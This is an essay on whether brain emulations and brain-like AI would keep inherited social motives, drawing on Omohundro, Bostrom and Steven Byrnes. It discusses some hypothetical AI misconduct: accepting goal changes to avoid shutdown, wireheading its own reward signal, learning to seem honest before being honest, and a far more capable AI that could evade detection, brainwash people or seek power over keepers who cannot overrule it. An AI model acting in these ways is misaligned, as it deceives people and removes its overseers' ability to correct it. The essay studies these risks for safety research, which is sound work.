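Omohundro allows for exceptions, one of which bears on dominance. A system in conflict with others might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its opponents know, so that they would believe the threat and be less likely to attack. An ape that could edit itself might therefore have a reason to become more vengeful. In his 2013 essay, Omohundro adds that a system may also accept changes to its goals if the likely alternative is worse, such as being shut down. Builders could use the threat of shutdown to strengthen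 or weaken the chimpanzee's drives.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes an approach called augmentation, which starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent, instead of designing good motives from scratch. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that enhanced emulations, for instance with added neurons, would avoid the problem of aligning an AI's goals altogether. This assumes that the motives survive enhancement, which Bostrom treats as uncertain. The example of the tripled chimpanzee shows that many separate conditions would have to hold for them to survive, even if every cell of the hypothalamus stayed the same.

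### New ways to satisfy an old drive

A drive can also survive intact and lead to different behaviour. Let A be the set of actions the original chimpanzee could think of, and B the larger set available to the enlarged one. If B contains everything in A, then

max R over B ≥ max R over A,

where R is the reward from the unchanged hypothalamus. The enlarged chimpanzee can do at least as well by its own drives as before, but its best action may be a completely different one.

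Suppose an hour with the ally is worth 7, minus 3 for the effort, for a total of 4. A warm, soft dummy that simulates grooming is worth 5 and takes no effort. The original chimpanzee visits the ally because it never thinks of making such a dummy, while the enlarged one builds the dummy and stays at home. The numbers are invented, but this kind of substitution is a real possibility, since lonely mice sought less company after running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, and Harlow and Suomi's isolated monkeys became calmer with heated dummies.

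In the extreme case, an emulated chimpanzee with access to its own software might simply turn up its reward signal. Omohundro calls this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres kept pressing a button and refused food and sex. He says that a chess robot will avoid it if its goal is to win games, but not if its goal is to increase the number in the register that counts its wins. An ape's brain contains something of each goal. Its learned preferences are about its ally, but the signal that trained them would respond the same way to a good enough imitation. Whether the chimpanzee turned up the signal would depend on whether it cared more about its ally or about how it felt.

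Humans are the best evidence on this point, since our cortex is roughly what the builders would give the chimpanzee. We have invented dolls, soap operas and chatbots, and we keep pets, yet most people still want real friends. One reason may be that company provides many signals at once, such as touch, approval and play, while substitutes usually provide only a few. The comparison is limited, though, because a simulated ape might be able to edit its own hypothalamus, which people can't do.

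The builders could watch for all this by keeping the original scan. They could run two copies of the chimpanzee from it, add neurons to one in small steps, and offer both the same choices between company, food and priority. Comparing their choices would reveal a shift too gradual for the animal to notice. The tests would have to run long enough for old habits to fade.

### Dominance, affiliation and empathy

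The dominance drive would probably survive enhancement. The cells that produce it are most likely in the part of the brain the builders left alone, people still care about status after a much larger change, and an ape would have no obvious reason to want it gone. It would look different, because a cleverer chimpanzee could get its way through alliances and bargains instead of biting. Its strength is harder to predict. Human ancestors may have become less aggressive through changes in brain chemistry that the builders wouldn't have copied, and extra input from the cortex could make the drive too easy to trigger. Even if the drive disappeared, the chimpanzee might still seek power as a means to other things.

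A general need for company would probably survive too, at least while the chimpanzee couldn't edit itself. Its attachments to particular individuals are more at risk, since they depend on learned connections between the cortex and the drives, and a sudden enlargement could scramble these. The attachments should be more likely to survive if the builders add neurons slowly and the chimpanzee's companions stay with it throughout. Later on, the main danger is that a chimpanzee that still wanted company, but could give itself the feeling of company, might gradually stop visiting anyone.

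Empathy is the least likely of the three drives to survive enhancement. Emotional contagion is simple and would probably remain, but acting for another's good depends on more parts of the brain working together, and chimpanzees have only a weak motive to help. A larger cortex would let the chimpanzee understand what its companion needed, perhaps without being asked, but the chimpanzee would also become better at looking away, finding excuses or removing its own distress. Our ancestors became more helpful as their brains grew, but their chemistry probably changed too, as did the way they raised their young, if Burkart and colleagues are right. Tripling the cortex would not reproduce either change, so the enhanced chimpanzee might understand others as well as a person does and still help them no more than it did before.

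## Whether inherited social motives would make such a mind safe

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a mind copied from a brain would be safer than one designed from scratch. They mainly fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do by itself whatever people can do, would pursue its goals without caring what happens to anyone. Nobody knows how to write concern for others into such a program, but the brains of social animals already have mechanisms for it.

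Steven Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, and that if people can't, no plan will save us. This shows only that a good outcome is possible, because many people are cruel. An emulated macaque also may not be human-like in the ways that matter.

### Two routes to brain-like AI

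Byrnes imagines programmers who have worked out how the cortex learns and can run something similar on a computer. They must decide what to put in the program's reward function. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a podcast interview with Byrnes, distinguishes two approaches, "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI".

On the first route, the programmers choose goals and try to plant them in the AI. Byrnes explains in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that the AI would keep learning and inventing afterwards, and its planted desires might not keep their intended meaning. An AI that wanted people to be healthy, for example, might revise its idea of health in ways its makers would hate. Byrnes also worries that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

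In the second route, programmers write a reward function modelled on human social drives and let the AI develop its own attachments and scruples. Byrnes thinks both routes have severe problems and now sees them as two points on a spectrum.

The builders of an emulation copy the animal's reward function, including the parts nobody understands, instead of writing their own. Most of what Byrnes says about the second route still applies, and he expects emulated people to share some of its dangers.

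Byrnes derives four social rewards from a single circuit, and he would give an AI two of them, sympathy and the wish for approval. He would leave out the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In people, the wish for approval works against this, because someone who wants to be well thought of learns to take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what others want. The two drives would have to be balanced, and Byrnes doesn't know what the right balance is.

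The wish for approval could also teach an AI to deceive, because people react to whether someone seems honest. An AI would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. Byrnes therefore prefers pride that grows out of something the AI already enjoys. For example, a person who hates being confused tends to admire others who work things out, and may come to take pride in being clear and truthful. Byrnes sees himself in this description. He admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but had never met a human would propose such a convoluted scheme.

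In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revised edition of his essays, Byrnes argues that a good upbringing would not be enough to make such a mind safe. Children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits for ones that suit them better. An AI that kept learning would likewise settle into whatever habits suited its drives and surroundings. The evidence from monkeys supports this only in part. Monkeys that Harlow isolated for six months recovered in good company, but monkeys isolated for a year did not recover in the playroom.

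### Borrowing abilities from the brain

The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* proposes a broader research programme in which neuroscientists would help make AI safer in three ways.

The first is robustness. Adding carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, to a photograph of a chihuahua can make an image-recognition program confidently label the dog a microwave. Brains cope much better with unfamiliar situations, and engineers could try to copy the features that make this possible. The second is specification, or getting an AI to do what people mean when their instructions are ambiguous. The third is verification. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying complex biological networks, and their methods may help people check what is happening inside artificial ones.

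The essay warns against assuming that everything human is safe, and adds that "we don't have to import brains wholesale". It also concedes that scientists know little about most of the abilities it wants to borrow. Even if the programme reproduced these abilities, they would not supply a social motive, because a swindler needs to understand what people mean as much as a friend does. The programme could make an AI better at following instructions and harder to fool, but it would not give the AI a reason to care about the people giving them.

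### Spite, favourites and unequal power

A programmer can leave spite out of an AI, but the builders of an emulation would have to remove it from a working brain. If Byrnes is right, the circuit that produces spite also produces compassion. He has worried that the social emotions might be inseparable even in a designed AI, so that removing envy would damage the rest. Primates also direct their concern mainly towards relatives and allies, and people might not belong to either group.

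One reader pointed out to Byrnes that people care a great deal about other people, less about apes, still less about octopuses and not at all about microbes. If the underlying rule is to be kind to whatever resembles oneself, the reader argued, an AI that inherited the rule would be kind to other AIs. Byrnes doubted that resemblance is the rule, since dogs can be friendly to goats, and people are fond of elephants because of their faces and the way they move. He thinks crude detectors in the brainstem matter more. The human face detector, for instance, seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs arranged in an inverted triangle.

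This is fairly good news for a designed AI, because programmers could train an ordinary image classifier to recognise people and connect it to the reward function. An emulation, however, would come with detectors that evolved to recognise its own species. If these responded weakly to people, the builders would have to adjust them without disturbing the circuits that receive their signals.

An AI that didn't see people as worth caring about could treat them as people treat bacteria, while one that cared about teddy bears could spend resources on them that people needed. Getting the detectors right at the start might not be enough, because learning and motivation keep changing whom we care about. Byrnes points out that someone may read a blog post and begin to care about bees.

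In 2025, Byrnes's greatest concern about the second route was that human social instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power. His 2026 essay presents this debate as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are honest partly because they might be caught, but that a far more capable AI could make plans in which being caught was inconceivable, and could brainwash people into adoring it if it wanted admiration. The optimist replies that people also take pride in behaving well in private. Some even care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they can't use brainwashing to win a cartoon character's approval.

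The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One ruler is weak evidence, and Lee needed other people's cooperation, while a superhuman AI might not need it. Byrnes concludes that some motives can persist despite a large imbalance of power, but only if the mind is set up in a particular way.

A copied macaque looks less promising here than a copied person. No experiment described so far suggests that monkeys take private pride in restraint, and our macaque gives way to the higher-ranking female at least partly because defiance could get her bitten. If the copy controlled its own enclosure and its keepers could not overrule it, it would no longer have that reason to give way. It might also seek power over them simply because power is useful.

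### A bonobo, a macaque or a person

The choice of animal affects several of these dangers. A rhesus macaque is a poor template for the second route because she may want approval only from the few animals that groom her, and making her more intelligent would not give her a conscience based on pride. Rhesus macaques also have a strict hierarchy, and researchers found no sign that bystanders comfort the loser of a fight.

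A bonobo would be a better choice if the main fear is lethal hostility to outsiders. Bonobos from different groups sometimes groom each other and share food, whereas male chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours. But male bonobos are often aggressive, and the bonobos that cooperated across groups had met many times. A bonobo copy might be kind to its keepers but indifferent to the billions of people it had never met. Its tolerance could also depend on living conditions that the simulation didn't reproduce.

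Emulating a human brain would avoid the problem of detectors tuned to another species. People can also apply a moral rule to strangers, which gives them a reason to behave well when sympathy fails. But they can hold grudges for decades and pursue status through institutions, and an enhanced person could do both more effectively. In 2018 Yudkowsky said he would more or less trust two people, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Carl Shulman, with control of the universe and expect them to hand it back later. Byrnes has shown the remark to many people, and some thought it obvious and others naive.

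The choice of whom to emulate therefore matters a great deal, but even a good choice, copied perfectly, leaves a political problem. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum post, argued that enhanced emulations would be far more powerful than everyone else. Very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

### The cortex may work first

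These comparisons assume a complete brain, but the builders may get a partial one working years earlier. One forum comment addressed to emulation researchers warns that the cortex is probably the easiest part to emulate because it is relatively uniform. It is also easier to test whether a system solves problems than whether it gets angry at the right times. A working cortex without the parts that produce caring could be very capable, but the usual reason for trusting an emulation would no longer apply.

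Chen and Macosko's cell counts support the first half of this warning, because they show that the cortex has less cell variety to model than the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex is also easier to record from.

The forum post extends the warning to emulation research in general. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that any project aimed at one would first spend years able to run only some of the brain's parts or algorithms, which AI companies would be better placed than the project to exploit. The author thinks solving the whole problem would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

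Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data could make this worse. Suppose researchers don't know how certain neurons change over a week, so they train the model until it performs well on tasks. Training can make the model more capable without making it more like the original brain. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then gradually drift away as it learned in ways no human does.

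The author considers three ways to avoid the danger and sees a problem with each. A single project could work in secret, but word would probably leak over so many years. A project could try to copy the brain without understanding any of it, but in practice it would need to build and test models of small parts. It could leave out slow changes in the neurons, such as those that store long-term memories, but the copy would then be accurate for perhaps a minute and hardly more useful than a language model.

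The post's author doesn't claim that brain research has contributed much to AI so far, and attributes its small contribution to the difficulty of neuroscience. The argument is therefore a forecast, and it depends on the cortex's learning methods still being useful to AI companies when researchers understand them. They may not be if other kinds of AI have already overtaken the brain.

Byrnes mostly agrees with the post. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he had already argued that researchers working towards emulation would understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AGI before they could emulate anyone. But in his replies to the post he defends mapping the brain's wiring, especially in the steering subsystem. He estimates that this subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons, and that laboratories such as Dulac's characterise about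 ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which to study first, but he thinks it would reveal little new about how the cortex learns, because smaller studies have already examined the cortex's repeating circuits in detail.

The post's author answered that an emulation project would map the cortex as well. The author also distrusts this kind of argument, because AI researchers have often justified speeding up AI by promising safety benefits, with bad results. Byrnes replied that this record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would answer part of the objection, but it would be less useful, because a social drive has to connect with what the cortex has learned about particular companions.

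Another commenter thought the post underestimated how cautious a project could be. In the commenter's view, a sensible team would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a small primate before attempting a person, and would test each emulation against the living animal. The commenter was confident that an emulated mouse could never become a runaway superintelligence, and thought the same was mostly true of animals up to the level of a chimpanzee. The commenter also argued that if a chimpanzee emulation worked, the team could probably emulate a human safely without understanding anything more, but offered no evidence for this step.

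This sequence would produce a monkey copy on the way to a human one. Its advantage over most work on AI safety is that researchers can compare each copy with an animal. But they would need to test the copy's social motives as well as its skills, and keep testing for months. Those tests would not remove another danger the commenter conceded, which is that emulating a monkey might reveal a powerful learning algorithm that an AI company could take.

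### When emulation could arrive

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that emulation will probably come too late to make advanced AI safer. It cites an estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* by Max Schons, who also worked on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates are optimistic, and Schons allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even *Digital people could make AI safer*, an essay that favours emulated people, gives them only a small chance of arriving first.

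AGI could then speed up the work, but not finish it in weeks. Researchers need to learn how neurons change over hours and days, and each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature before they can experiment on it. They would then have to emulate at least one mouse and check the emulation before scanning a person. The memo estimates that the whole process would take six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. It suggests that a cautious team might test monkeys too, so the first macaque emulation may be a quality check for a human one.

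Emulated people would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips per person, at about $40,000 an hour. If the cost scales with the number of neurons, a macaque, which has 6 billion, would need about 1,400 chips, at $2,800 an hour. A human emulation could run at up to about five times normal speed. At a hundred times, the chips would have one millionth of a second for each step of the simulation, which is about how long one exchange of signals across the network takes. Templeton's thousand experiments a day, each covering years of an ape's life, would need much faster hardware or a much simpler model.

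According to the memo, a copied person would probably be no more trustworthy than an AI that its developers had designed, inspected and tested. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be "effectively drunk or insane". This is a reasonable fear for monkey emulations too, given the evidence on receptors and neuromodulators. The comparison with AI is less certain because it assumes that developers will understand their own systems well.

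The author sees no role for emulation unless governments halt further AI development worldwide, because ordinary AI would otherwise outclass it. The memo then estimates how much $100 million spent before AGI would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Time saved in building emulations | 0.3 months |
| Chance that this gets them ready before the halt collapses | 0.3% |
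| Chance that emulations are useful for safety at all | 10% |
| Chance of a worldwide halt, if they are | 10% |
| Reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

Multiplying the last four figures gives a reduction of three in a million. The 0.3% comes from a simple model. Suppose that the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month and that emulations take T months to build. Saving Δ months helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those months, and the probability of that is roughly

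hΔe^(−hT).

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), or about 0.9% with T = 12 and Δ = 0.3. The author reduces it to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be that favorable.

The two 10% figures are guesses, but even if emulations were certain to be useful and a halt were certain to happen, the result would rise a hundredfold to only three in 10,000. The result depends just as much on how much time early funding would save. The memo assumes that AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier research, so early funding would be worth more if some slow experiment had to start years in advance. Spending as much as the AI industry does could also bring emulation forward substantially, and a long delay in AGI would give researchers more time to develop it.

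Harm from the research could also change the answer, and the memo and the forum post disagree about how much to expect. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI. The forum post raises the concern that successful emulation research would contribute a great deal. If that is right, even a small chance of speeding up dangerous AI could outweigh a benefit of three in a million.

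According to the memo, neuroscience might still reveal something useful about how brains form values long before anyone completes an emulation. On Byrnes's second route, that knowledge could be more valuable than the emulation itself. Programmers who learned how a macaque's hypothalamus responds to a companion's distress could adapt that circuit for an AI, leaving out the macaque's drive to compete with rivals, without emulating its brain.
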